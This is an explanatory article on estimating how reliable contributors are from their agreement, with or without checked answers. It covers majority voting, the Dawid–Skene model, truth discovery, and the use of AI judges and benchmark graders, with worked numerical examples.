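# Estimating contributor reliability with and without external checks on their work

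## The problem of weighing contributors who disagree

Many systems collect answers from people or programs that disagree, and their operators must decide whom to believe. A map company receives three different phone numbers for one restaurant. A research team pays strangers to label photographs and gets conflicting labels. Estimating contributor reliability means working out how much weight to give each source, often before anyone has seen the right answers and sometimes when no right answer exists.

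*Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration* (Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2011) describes two reputation systems, one for Google Maps users' edits to business listings and one for Wikipedia. A phone number in a listing is right or wrong, and anyone can check it by calling. (Some businesses have several phone lines or websites, a complication Adler and colleagues mostly set aside.) If one Wikipedia editor rewrites the opening of an article about a dead politician and another changes it back, no similar check can settle which opening is correct. Wikipedia articles also do not converge on a final version that could serve as a standard, because people keep adding to them and refining them.

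Both systems had to work out whose edits to trust. The Maps system inferred the correct listings and the users' accuracy together, while the Wikipedia system credited editors whose changes later editors kept. Most methods for this problem resemble one of these two.

A *contributor* is anyone or anything that supplies answers, edits or ratings, such as a person, a website or an AI model. An *item* is one question, claim or piece of work on which contributors report, such as one restaurant's phone number. The *hidden true answer* is the correct answer to an item, which exists but which the system's operator has not observed. An *external check* is evidence about an item that does not come from contributors' opinions, such as the result of calling the restaurant or running a piece of software to see whether it works.

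The simplest measure of a contributor's *reliability* is how often their reports match the true answer, but this single number can mislead. Suppose 95 of 100 shops on a map are open and five have closed for good. A contributor who reports "open" every time is right 95% of the time but doesn't help find the closed shops. A *confusion matrix* is a fuller description, a table that gives, for each true answer, the probability of each answer the contributor might give. Here it would show that the contributor is right about every open shop and wrong about every closed one.

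Either way, reliability is a relation between reports and the truth. This makes it hard to apply to the politician's article, where a system can instead compute a *reputation score*, a number that summarises how others have treated or rated a contributor's work. Reliability and reputation may be correlated, since careful editors presumably get reverted less. But an editor's work can also survive because everyone else on the page shares the same mistake.

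### Three situations

In paid crowd work, companies or researchers hand out small tasks to many people online. They commonly gauge a new worker by slipping in a *control question*, whose answer they already know, as *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes. A set of items with externally checked answers is an *answer key*. With a key, estimating reliability is mostly a matter of counting correct answers. But keys are expensive to make, and the estimate is useful only if a worker's record on the control questions carries over to all the others.

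It is easy to stop using an external check without noticing. The methods that *Confident in the Crowd* tests weight each worker by past accuracy, but they measure that accuracy against the crowd's consensus. Because that consensus comes from the contributors' own opinions, it is not an external check, though it may be a sensible substitute for one.

More often a true answer exists but nobody has checked it, as with listings in the Maps system. Checking a listing could, in the worst case, mean sending someone to the address, which nobody will do for every shop on the map. Weighing users' reports to pick the most likely phone number requires knowing how reliable each user is, but counting each user's errors requires knowing the correct numbers. *Joint inference* estimates both the users' reliability and the correct numbers from the same reports, using each to help estimate the other.

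Joint inference needs no checked answers, but it does assume that each item has a correct answer. Someone could later test the result against that answer, for example by calling a restaurant to see whether the phone number inferred for it is right. In Adler and colleagues' view, the existence of a correct answer matters mainly because assuming it determines which algorithms a designer can use, since comparing the data with the correct answers is often too expensive.

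Some items have no agreed fact behind them, or none that anyone can practically check. The opening of the politician's article is one example, if the dispute is about emphasis. Another is whether a bridge design would survive a flood that comes once in five hundred years. That question has an answer, but nobody can check even a small sample of such answers to see how reliable the contributors are. A small sample would help, just as phoning twenty restaurants gives some evidence about the accuracy of the method that filled in the other million. Without one, designers rely on how contributors treat one another's work. They build reputation scores or use *peer prediction*, which scores a report by how well it predicts other contributors' reports.

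These situations are not sharply separated. An editor can check the dates of birth in a Wikipedia article but not its choices of emphasis. Items can also become checkable over time. A question on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, has no checkable answer while trading is open but usually has one afterwards. Sometimes what counts as the truth is partly a modelling decision. Adler and colleagues suggest that it can be useful to treat each seller on the auction site eBay as having an intrinsic "honesty", which buyers' ratings help to estimate. It seems doubtful that honesty is one fixed quantity per seller, but assuming so lets a designer treat ratings as noisy measurements of it.

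### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine reports is majority voting, which gives every contributor one vote, regardless of reliability, and takes the most common answer. It needs no answer key and hardly any computation, and it does better than one might expect.

Take three contributors and an item with two possible answers. Each contributor is right 70% of the time, and one contributor's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. It is also right if exactly two are right. For any given pair that has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and there are three possible pairs, which makes 0.441. So

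0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784,

and three contributors who are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78.4% of the time. With five such contributors the figure is 83.7%.

If each contributor is right with probability *p*, the majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is larger than *p* when *p* is between one half and one, and smaller than *p* when *p* is between zero and one half. For example, if three contributors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

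The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The threshold of one half can be explained by adding two voters to an odd number of voters. The new voters can change the outcome only if it was decided by a single vote, so we can assume that the earlier votes were tied and the last voter broke the tie. The new voters correct a wrong outcome if the last voter was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They overturn a right outcome if the last voter was right and both of them are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger when *p* is above one half and smaller when *p* is below it, so below one half each added pair makes the majority less likely to be right.

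These results assume that the question has an objectively correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption behind results of this kind. Editors can vote on the opening of the politician's article, and the vote may be a good way to end the argument, but the 78.4% figure does not apply to it.

The calculation also assumes that the contributors are equally skilled. If one contributor is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the average is still 70%. The majority is then right 79.2% of the time, slightly more than before, but anyone who followed the best contributor would be right 90% of the time. When the strong contributor says A and the two weaker ones say B, the majority vote selects B. Yet if A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or four to one.

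Majority voting in crowd work gives a spammer the same vote as a diligent worker, as *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) points out, and this is the main complaint against it. The obvious remedy is to estimate each worker's reliability and weight the votes accordingly, but the gain in practice can be disappointing. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that majority voting beat most of the statistical models on many real crowdsourced datasets, and that the best earlier method beat it only by a small margin. Part of the reason is probably that the weights are themselves estimates. It is easy to favour a contributor who is known to be right 90% of the time, but a system that has seen six answers from each worker has to guess who that contributor is, and a bad guess can do more harm than equal votes would.

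The other assumption is that errors are independent. If all three contributors copied the phone number from the same old coupon, they are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each contributor alone. AI models' errors can also be far from independent. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 prediction-market questions with known outcomes. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority should have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 82.93% of the time.

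### Grading AI systems, and grading the graders

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers and outside testers measure these models with *benchmarks*, sets of test items with a method for scoring the replies. If the reply is a number or a multiple-choice letter, a short program can compare it with an answer key. But a court case has many acceptable summaries, and paying qualified people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. Testers therefore often use an *AI judge*, a language model that applies a given set of criteria to another model's output.

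*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes AI judges as cheaper and faster than human graders. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), suggests using them for items whose answers a program cannot verify, provided that evaluators compare the judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample.

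The condition is there because both the model under test and the judge are contributors whose reliability has to be estimated. For the model, this means finding out how good its outputs are. The judge's items are those outputs and its reports are grades, so for the judge it means finding out how good the grades are.

A judge that scores consistently can still be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. High agreement with the reference verdicts can also mislead, because if most outputs are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the reference most of the time. Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) applied such a correction to 541,000 judgments by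 21 models and found that, for every model, raw agreement overstated its ability to tell good outputs from bad by 33 to 41 percentage points.

Physics benchmarks show how much a poor rater can distort estimates of a contributor's reliability. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers re-examine the apparent failures of AI models on widely used benchmarks. Across four of these benchmarks, they reviewed the 250 questions on which the grading had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The physicists blamed the model for 12 of the failures. In 143 cases, the question or its reference answer was defective. In the remaining 95, the question was sound and the model's answer was correct, but the grader had marked it wrong. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

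The proportions do not apply to benchmark questions in general, because these were the questions where everything had gone wrong. The effect on the scores was still large. On PHYBench, one of the four benchmarks, the model's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the auditors removed 13 faulty questions out of 100 and replaced the grader.

Of the 95 grading errors, 88 came from two benchmarks that grade with fixed rules, so AI judges were not to blame for most of them. Ansari and colleagues also used an AI judge for their own corrected scores. But the audit of these four benchmarks covered only rejected answers, so it could not detect wrong answers that a too lenient judge had accepted.

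Another option is to choose items that need no judge. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many of which had formulas as answers. They considered using an AI judge to decide whether two formulas were equivalent an extraneous source of error, so they gave the models specific values to put into the formulas and compared the resulting numbers. One problem could not be converted this way. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so the answer key had to allow for the different conventions the models had chosen.

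## Inferring true answers and contributor reliability together

Joint inference rests on a circular idea. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) give the general principle in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*: a source that often provides true information is reliable, and information that reliable sources support is probably true. Because each estimate depends on the other, methods usually start with a guess. A program can begin by treating all contributors as equally reliable and taking the most common answer to each item. It then counts how often each contributor disagrees with those answers, gives less weight to those who disagree often, and works out the answers again. It repeats the cycle, using the new answers to update the weights, until the results stop changing.

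The first guess at the true answers comes from majority voting. If contributors are usually right, disagreeing with the majority is a rough sign of carelessness. Giving careless contributors less weight then improves the answers, which improves the next estimate of carelessness. If the majority is mostly wrong to begin with, the procedure gives more weight to contributors who share its mistakes.

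### The Dawid–Skene model

This problem arose in medicine before it arose on the web. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often each clinician makes mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true condition. In their example, several anaesthetists rate the same patient's fitness for surgery and disagree, and no laboratory test can settle which category the patient belongs in. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for fitting the model, also uses anaesthetists as an example, along with dentists assessing teeth. In both cases the aim is to get a better assessment than a single expert would give and to learn what kinds of mistakes each expert makes.

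The model is a simple account of how the reports came about. Each item has one true answer, and each contributor reports an answer with probabilities that depend on the true one. Write

- *π*(*k*) for the proportion of items whose true answer is *k*,
- *e*ⱼ(*l* | *k*) for the probability that contributor *j* reports *l* when the true answer is *k*,
- *r*ᵢⱼ for contributor *j*'s report on item *i*.

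For any one contributor, the values of *e* make up the confusion matrix. The model also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one contributor's error says nothing about another's. This allows us to multiply the contributors' probabilities together. Since the true answer is unknown, we add up the result over all the answers it might be:

probability of the reports on item *i* = Σₖ *π*(*k*) × ∏ⱼ *e*ⱼ(*r*ᵢⱼ | *k*).

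Multiplying these over all the items gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole set of reports for given values of *π* and *e*. Dawid and Skene look for the values that maximize the likelihood. No direct formula gives these values, so Dawid and Skene use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps.

The E-step holds the confusion matrices fixed and computes how probable each answer is for each item, using Bayes' rule:

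*p*ᵢ(*k*) = *π*(*k*) ∏ⱼ *e*ⱼ(*r*ᵢⱼ | *k*) ÷ Σₘ *π*(*m*) ∏ⱼ *e*ⱼ(*r*ᵢⱼ | *m*).

The M-step holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates everything else:

*e*ⱼ(*l* | *k*) = (sum of *p*ᵢ(*k*) over the items on which *j* reported *l*) ÷ (sum of *p*ᵢ(*k*) over all items on which *j* reported),

*π*(*k*) = average of *p*ᵢ(*k*) over all items.

The M-step only involves counting, though the counts can be fractions. If an item has an 80% chance of being a "yes", a contributor who said yes gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer.

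With a confusion matrix, the same contributor's reports can carry very different weights depending on the answer given. Suppose a cautious anaesthetist passes 60% of fit patients and 5% of unfit ones. A pass from this anaesthetist multiplies the odds that the patient is fit by 0.6/0.05 = 12, while a refusal divides them by only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4. For the contributor who reports every shop as open, the factor is 1, because the report is equally likely whether the shop is open or closed. The algorithm therefore gives this contributor's reports no weight, despite their 95% accuracy.

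### One round with numbers

For a yes-or-no item, the E-step amounts to multiplying odds. Take the earlier case of one strong contributor against two weaker ones. Anna, who is right 90% of the time, says yes, while Ben and Carla, who are each right 60% of the time, say no. Starting from even odds, Anna's report multiplies the odds of yes by 9 and each of the other two multiplies them by 2/3, so the odds are

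9 × (2/3)² = 4,

which gives yes a probability of 0.8.

Now suppose the three contributors have answered five items. To keep the arithmetic short, each has a single reliability instead of a full matrix, and the prior odds stay even.

| Item | Anna | Ben | Carla | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 0.10 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 0.90 |
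| 5 | no | no | no | 0.05 |

The M-step estimates how many of Ben's answers were right. His "no" on item 1 has a 0.20 chance of being right, and his other four answers have chances of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. These add up to an expected 3.90 correct answers out of five, so his estimated reliability rises from 60% to 78%. Anna's stays at 90%. Carla's falls to 46%, and since that is below one half, her "no" on item 1 now counts slightly in favour of yes. Rerunning the E-step with these figures gives odds of about three to one for yes on item 1, or 75%.

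If we keep iterating, Anna's estimated reliability approaches 100% and item 1 becomes a certain yes. Five items are too little evidence for that much certainty. If we instead start with all three contributors at 70%, Ben's estimated reliability approaches 100% and item 1 becomes a certain no. The observed reports are exactly equally probable under both results, so only the starting guess determines which one we get.

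Real datasets are larger and rarely so evenly balanced, but both problems still occur in milder form. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to get their estimates. It is sure in that no round lowers the likelihood, but it can still stop at a peak that is not the highest. The overconfidence comes from having too little data for the number of quantities being estimated. With four possible answers, a confusion matrix contains 12 independent numbers, and many crowd workers answer fewer than 12 items. Later versions of the model address this by starting from a prior guess about each worker's matrix or by grouping workers with similar matrices.

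### Crowdsensus on Google Maps

Adler and colleagues' Google Maps system, Crowdsensus, takes a list of statements as input. Each statement records the value a user gave for an attribute of a business, such as a restaurant's phone number. The program builds a network of users and attributes, with a link between a user and an attribute for each statement. Each user has a *truthfulness*, the estimated probability that the user is telling the truth about attribute values, which starts at the same default for everyone.

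In each round, the program passes the users' truthfulness values along the links, so that every attribute has a list of proposed values and an estimate of how truthful each proposer is. It uses this list to compute a probability for each proposed value. (The probabilities can add up to less than one, presumably because all the proposed values may be wrong.) It then passes these probabilities back along the links and uses them to re-estimate each user's truthfulness. Over many rounds, evidence about a user from a restaurant in one town can affect which phone number the program infers for a shop in another. The program outputs a likely value for each attribute and a truthfulness score for each user. Users never see the scores, so the designers could use algorithms that would be hard to explain to them.

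Adler and colleagues first computed the probabilities with standard Bayesian inference, much as in the E-step above. This did poorly on real listings because there are only a few ways to learn a restaurant's phone number, such as asking at the restaurant or reading it on a coupon, so a hundred users' reports of a number are not independent. Adler and colleagues replaced the standard method with algorithms that allow for this, though they don't publish the details. They also wrote separate algorithms for different types of attribute, because two users who place a café five metres apart more or less agree, while two who report phone numbers that differ in one digit disagree.

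The published test simulates 100 users and 1,000 attributes, each with ten possible values. Ten randomly chosen users report on each attribute. Every user has a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, of giving the correct value, and otherwise picks one of the ten values at random. Crowdsensus got 2.8% of the attributes wrong, while a single round of Bayesian inference that ignored users' reputations got 7.9% wrong. The correlation between users' true and estimated truthfulness was 0.988. With five reports per attribute, the error rates were 12.6% and 22%, and the correlation was 0.972.

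Knowing how reliable each user was cut errors by almost two thirds in the first case and by somewhat less than half in the second. The simulated conditions favor the method, though. Each simulated user makes about 100 statements, which is plenty to judge them by. Wrong answers are spread over many values, so two users seldom make the same mistake. Even a user who knows the answer only half the time gives the correct value with probability 0.55 and any particular wrong value with probability 0.05, so their report multiplies the odds of the value they give by 11 relative to any other. The simulated users also err independently, and the program uses the standard Bayesian method, which did poorly on real maps because real users don't err independently. Adler and colleagues give no error rates for real listings.

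### Websites that contradict each other

The same problem arises when a program gathers facts from the web, where researchers call it *truth discovery*. Li and colleagues give the height of Mount Everest as an example. Google's top results included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most common figure was 29,035, but Wikipedia's 29,029 was the accepted height at the time.

Many truth discovery methods treat this as an optimization problem. They look for a weight *w* for each source *s* and a true value *v*\* for each object *o* that together minimise

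Σₒ Σₛ *w*ₛ × *d*(*v*ₒₛ, *v*ₒ\*),

where *v*ₒₛ is what source *s* claims about object *o* and *d* measures how far the claim is from the supposed truth. A claim far from the truth adds a lot to the total if its source has a high weight. The total is therefore small when the true values lie close to the claims of heavily weighted sources and the sources with the largest errors have low weights. There has to be some constraint on the weights as well, since otherwise setting them all to zero would give a perfect score. To solve the problem, a program fixes the weights and finds the best true values, then fixes the true values and finds the best weights, and so on. These are the same two alternating steps as before, without the probabilities.

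When answers can only match or differ, *d* is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and a weighted vote gives the best true values. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
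| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Majority voting gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace and produces no winner for Gandhi's. Truth discovery gets all six birthplaces right because it rates Source 2 as the most reliable and gives its answers enough weight to override the other two sources.

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes several weighting rules, including one that sets a source's weight to −ln(its errors ÷ the errors of the worst source). Suppose the program starts with a majority vote and happens to break the tie over Gandhi's birthplace in favour of Porbandar. Measured against those answers, the three sources have four errors, one error and two errors, so their weights are 0, 1.39 and 0.69. In the next vote Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.39 to 0.69, and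 every answer is correct. If the tie instead breaks in favour of Mumbai, Sources 2 and 3 swap weights, and the next vote wrongly keeps Kenya as Obama's birthplace and changes George Washington's to Maryland. With six objects and three sources, one random tie-break can determine which source ends up with the most weight.

Numerical answers need a different distance. If *d* is the squared difference, the best estimate of the true value is the weighted average of the claims. Giving the Wikipedia figure for Everest four times the weight of each of the other two moves the estimate from 29,022 feet to 29,025.5. This is closer to the accepted figure, but no source reported it. If *d* is the absolute difference, the best estimate is the weighted median, here 29,029, which is always one of the reported values or lies between two of them.

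In a probabilistic version for numbers, each claim is the true value plus a normally distributed error. A source's weight is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a source whose figures are usually close to the estimated truth gets a high weight. Some models add a separate bias for each contributor. For example, if someone guessing heights from photographs is always five centimetres too high, their guesses are very useful once that bias is subtracted.

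Most sources make only a few claims, so their error rates are hard to estimate. *Towards Veracity Challenge in Big Data*, by Gao, Li and colleagues, describes a method that bases each source's weight on a pessimistic estimate of its error variance, the upper end of a confidence interval. If three sources have the same average squared error but have made 100 claims, ten claims and one claim, the first gets about twice the weight of the second and about 200 times the weight of the third.

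Websites also copy from one another, which makes the number of sites that repeat a claim weak evidence that it is true. Gao and colleagues describe a way to detect copying from shared errors. Two good sources will agree on many true facts, but if they also share many mistakes, one has probably copied from the other. To find out which, a program can compare each source's accuracy on the items they share with its accuracy on the rest. A source that is much better or worse on the shared items is probably the copier.

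### Hard items

The models so far treat all items as equally difficult. Gao and colleagues show a quiz question for which this assumption fails badly. It asks which of 16, 25, 36 and 49 is the sum of two smaller square numbers. Half the crowd chose 16, and only 30% chose the correct answer, 25 (9 + 16).

A model named GLAD gives each item its own difficulty. The probability that a contributor with ability *q* answers an item correctly is

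1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*dq*)),

where *d* is a positive number that is larger for easier items. A contributor with *q* = 2 is right 88% of the time when *d* = 1 but only 55% of the time when *d* = 0.1. As *d* approaches zero, everybody is reduced to tossing a coin. Under this model, a mistake on a hard item says little about the person who made it, and a mistake on an easy one says a lot. The program estimates difficulty from the same reports as everything else, so it has one more unknown for every item.

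Other methods try to identify the people who can answer difficult questions, without modelling difficulty itself. Gao and colleagues report error rates for questions in ten levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, majority voting was wrong on 3.0% of questions and the method with cautious weights on 1.3%. At the hardest level, the error rates were 52.3% and 20.5%. A third method, which used the wording of the questions to estimate each person's expertise by topic, reduced the error at the hardest level to 11.4%. Majority voting already gets nearly all easy questions right, so weighting helps most on questions where the majority is usually wrong and a few people know the answer.

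### The 2017 comparison

These successes come from different datasets, and each method may suit the data on which its inventors tried it. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran 17 methods on the same five crowdsourced datasets. They had the correct answers for all or some of the items in each dataset, but used them only to score the methods. The table compares majority voting with two kinds of joint inference, one that gives each worker a single reliability and the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each worker a confusion matrix.

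| Task | Answers per item | Majority vote | Single reliability | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? (F1 score) | 3 | 59.05% | 63.59% | 71.59% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? (accuracy) | 20 | 93.31% | 95.10% | 96.00% |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? (accuracy) | 4.9 | 54.19% | 48.21% | 61.30% |
| How adult is a website's content? (accuracy) | 8.4 | 36.04% | 35.34% | 36.05% |

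The product task needs a different score, F1, because only about 12% of the pairs were the same product, so a worker who always answered "different" would be about 88% accurate. F1 combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct.

Dawid–Skene gained 12.5 points there, and Zheng and colleagues have a convincing explanation. It is easy to show that two products differ, because one difference between their listings is enough. Confirming that they are the same requires checking every detail, so workers were much worse at it. A confusion matrix measures these two abilities separately instead of averaging them into a single reliability.

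On the relevance task, the single-reliability model did six points worse than counting votes. The method with cautious weights, which had done very well on hard questions, did nine points worse than counting votes. Zheng and colleagues suspect that both methods are sensitive to low-quality workers, who were common in this dataset. The average worker was right only 53% of the time, with four options to choose from.

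On the adult-content task, the best of the ten methods that could be applied scored 36.50%, less than half a point above majority voting. This is strange, because the average worker on that dataset was right about 65% of the time. It is hard to see how a vote could do so much worse than a typical voter, unless the few workers who supplied most of the answers were much less accurate than the rest or shared the same misunderstanding. If so, weighting the votes could hardly have helped, because those workers would also have determined the consensus.

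In the fifth task, ten workers per item rated the strength of an emotion in a text from −100 to 100. The plain average was more accurate than every method that weighted workers by their estimated accuracy. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 17.84 points, compared with 18.97, 21.96 and 25.94 for the weighted methods. The individual workers' errors ranged from about 20 to 45, so combining the ratings helped a great deal.

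More elaborate models gained little accuracy for the extra computation. GLAD scored 60.17% on the product task, about one point above majority voting, and 53.59% on the relevance task, slightly below majority voting. It also took over an hour and a half on the relevance data, where Dawid–Skene took 11 seconds. Item difficulty surely matters, but three or five answers per item are not much data for estimating it.

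No method was best on all five datasets. Zheng and colleagues recommend Dawid–Skene as a robust default for items with a fixed set of answers, and majority voting for anyone who wants a simple method and has at least 20 answers per item. On the tweets, accuracy rose by around 20 points as the number of answers per item went from one to ten, and hardly rose after that. So an operator with few answers per item may gain more by collecting extra answers than by changing the algorithm.

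### Using people's confidence

People often know how sure they are of an answer, but none of these tests uses that information. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to rate the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. Half of the claims were true. Everyone rated every claim, producing 451,200 judgments.

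The simplest way to use confidence is to average the ratings, but it is better to average their *logits*. The logit of a rating *r* is ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *r* approaches 100%. Suppose one person rates a claim at 99% and two others rate it at 40%. A majority vote rejects the claim, and the plain average is about 60%. The average logit corresponds to 78%, because going from 98% to 99% represents much more evidence than going from 50% to 51%.

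This takes people at their word, and people are often overconfident. Stinson and colleagues correct for it by converting person *j*'s rating *r* into a probability whose logit is

logit(*r*)/*c*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is how much the person exaggerates and *b*ⱼ is a general leaning towards calling things true. If *c* is 2 and *b* is zero, a rating of 90% really means 75%. Estimating *c* and *b* in this way requires claims whose truth is known, and Stinson and colleagues used 600 of them.

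Their joint inference method needs no external checks. It extends Dawid and Skene's model from yes-or-no answers to ratings by dividing the scale into five equal ranges. For each person, it estimates how often their ratings of true claims fall into each range, and does the same for false claims. The EM algorithm then runs as before. Suppose someone puts 30% of true claims and 15% of false ones in the top range. Any rating from them in that range, whether 85% or 99%, doubles the odds that the claim is true.

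| Method | Claims with known answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | none | about 62% |
| Majority vote | none | about 70% |
| Average logit | none | about 77% |
| Average logit, corrected for each person | 600 | about 82% |
| Joint inference | none | about 83% |

The last three figures are for 50 or more ratings per claim, but majority voting got close to 70% with ten. Joint inference gained about 13 points over majority voting, and averaging logits alone gained roughly half of that. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, even though one method had 600 checked answers and the other had none. The experiment suited joint inference, because everybody rated all the claims and, as the model assumes, true and false claims were equally common. If each person rated only one claim, there would be no record from which to estimate anyone's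 habits.

Applying one correction to the whole group gave no improvement over the uncorrected average logit. Dividing everyone's logits by the same number doesn't change whether their average is above or below zero, so the group accepts the same claims. A single correction could change which claims are accepted only by adjusting for a shared leaning toward true or false. The gain came from accounting for differences between people, since a stated 90% is stronger evidence from some people than from others.

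Joint inference did less well at estimating how confident to be. Its probabilities were too close to 0% or 100%, because the model treats every rating as independent evidence, when many raters had presumably learned the same facts or myths from the same sources. Averaging the logits left the group underconfident, because it treats a hundred people who agree as no more convincing than one. The right level of confidence lies between these extremes and depends on how much of their evidence people share, which Stinson and colleagues' model does not estimate.

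## What agreement alone can and cannot reveal

Dawid and Skene's algorithm estimates each contributor's accuracy without any checked answers, using only the pattern of agreement between contributors. Two people who are usually right will usually agree, since a yes-or-no question has only one right answer, while someone who answers by tossing a coin will agree with each of them about half the time. With three contributors, a short calculation turns the agreement rates into accuracies. This calculation shows more clearly than the full algorithm where the estimates come from and how they go wrong.

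### Three contributors, three agreement rates

Let *p* be a contributor's chance of being right, and assume it is the same whether the true answer is yes or no. The algebra is simpler with a rescaled version, the *skill* *s* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a coin-tosser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two contributors agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this has probability

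*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = (1 + *s*₁*s*₂)/2.

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives the product *s*₁*s*₂. One product doesn't reveal either skill, but three contributors form three pairs, and

*s*₁² = (*s*₁*s*₂)(*s*₁*s*₃) ÷ (*s*₂*s*₃).

Agreement counts are enough to calculate the right-hand side. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) bases its estimation method on this identity.

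Suppose Nora and Omar agree on 74% of items, Nora and Petra on 66%, and Omar and Petra on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Nora's squared skill is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Omar's skill is then 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and Petra's is 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

The formula is exact only when the agreement rates are known exactly. With 100 items, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If Omar and Petra agreed on 57 items instead of 62, the formula would put Nora's accuracy at 102%. The errors are worst with weak contributors, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In Bonald and Combes' guarantee for their method, the number of items needed for a given precision grows with the fourth power of 1/*s* when everyone is equally skilled. By that guarantee,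 a crowd whose members are right 60% of the time needs 81 times as many items as one whose members are right 80% of the time. Bonald and Combes also prove that no other method can do much better.

The idea extends to items with more than two possible answers, where each contributor has a full confusion matrix. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, recover the matrices by counting how often each pair of contributors gives each pair of answers. Earlier methods with similar guarantees counted the answers of three contributors at a time, which takes more data. However, the simpler of the paper's two algorithms needs a specialist for every possible answer who hardly ever gives that answer when another one is correct. Different answers can have different specialists, and nobody needs to know who they are. Contributors don't all have to answer the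 same items, but each must share some items with several others.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Even when errors are independent and data are unlimited, one of the two conditions Bonald and Combes need is that at least three contributors are informative, meaning that their skill is not zero. If Petra answers by tossing a coin, she agrees with each of the others half the time, and the formula for Nora becomes zero divided by zero. That leaves only the 74% agreement between Nora and Omar, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as it fits 98% and 75%, and adding more coin-tossers doesn't help.

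The contributors must also be better than chance overall. If Nora were right 10% of the time, Omar 20% and Petra 30%, they would agree as often as before. The data would be the same if every true answer were reversed and everyone's rates of right and wrong answers were swapped, so something outside the data has to rule out the reversed version. Bonald and Combes assume that the skills add up to more than zero. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list other assumptions that researchers make, such as that nobody is worse than chance, or only that one particular contributor is no worse than chance. The last assumption is attractive because an operator often knows one person who meets it.

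The assumption looks safe for paid crowd work. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) cites earlier studies in which the worst workers answered at random rather than being systematically wrong. The assumption looks less safe for a quiz about popular myths. If most of the questions fooled most people, the method would label the myths as facts and rate the few who answered correctly as unreliable. If only some of the questions fooled most people, the method would get the overall direction right, but people would make the same mistakes on those questions, so their errors would no longer be independent.

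### Copies

Suppose two websites that republish the same feed take the place of Omar and Petra, and the feed is right 80% of the time. Nora, who is still right 90% of the time, agrees with each site on 74% of items, and the sites always agree with each other. The three products are 0.48, 0.48 and 1. Nora's estimated squared skill is 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 1 = 0.23, which gives an estimated accuracy of 74%. Each site's estimated squared skill is 0.48 × 1 ÷ 0.48 = 1, which gives an estimated accuracy of 100%.

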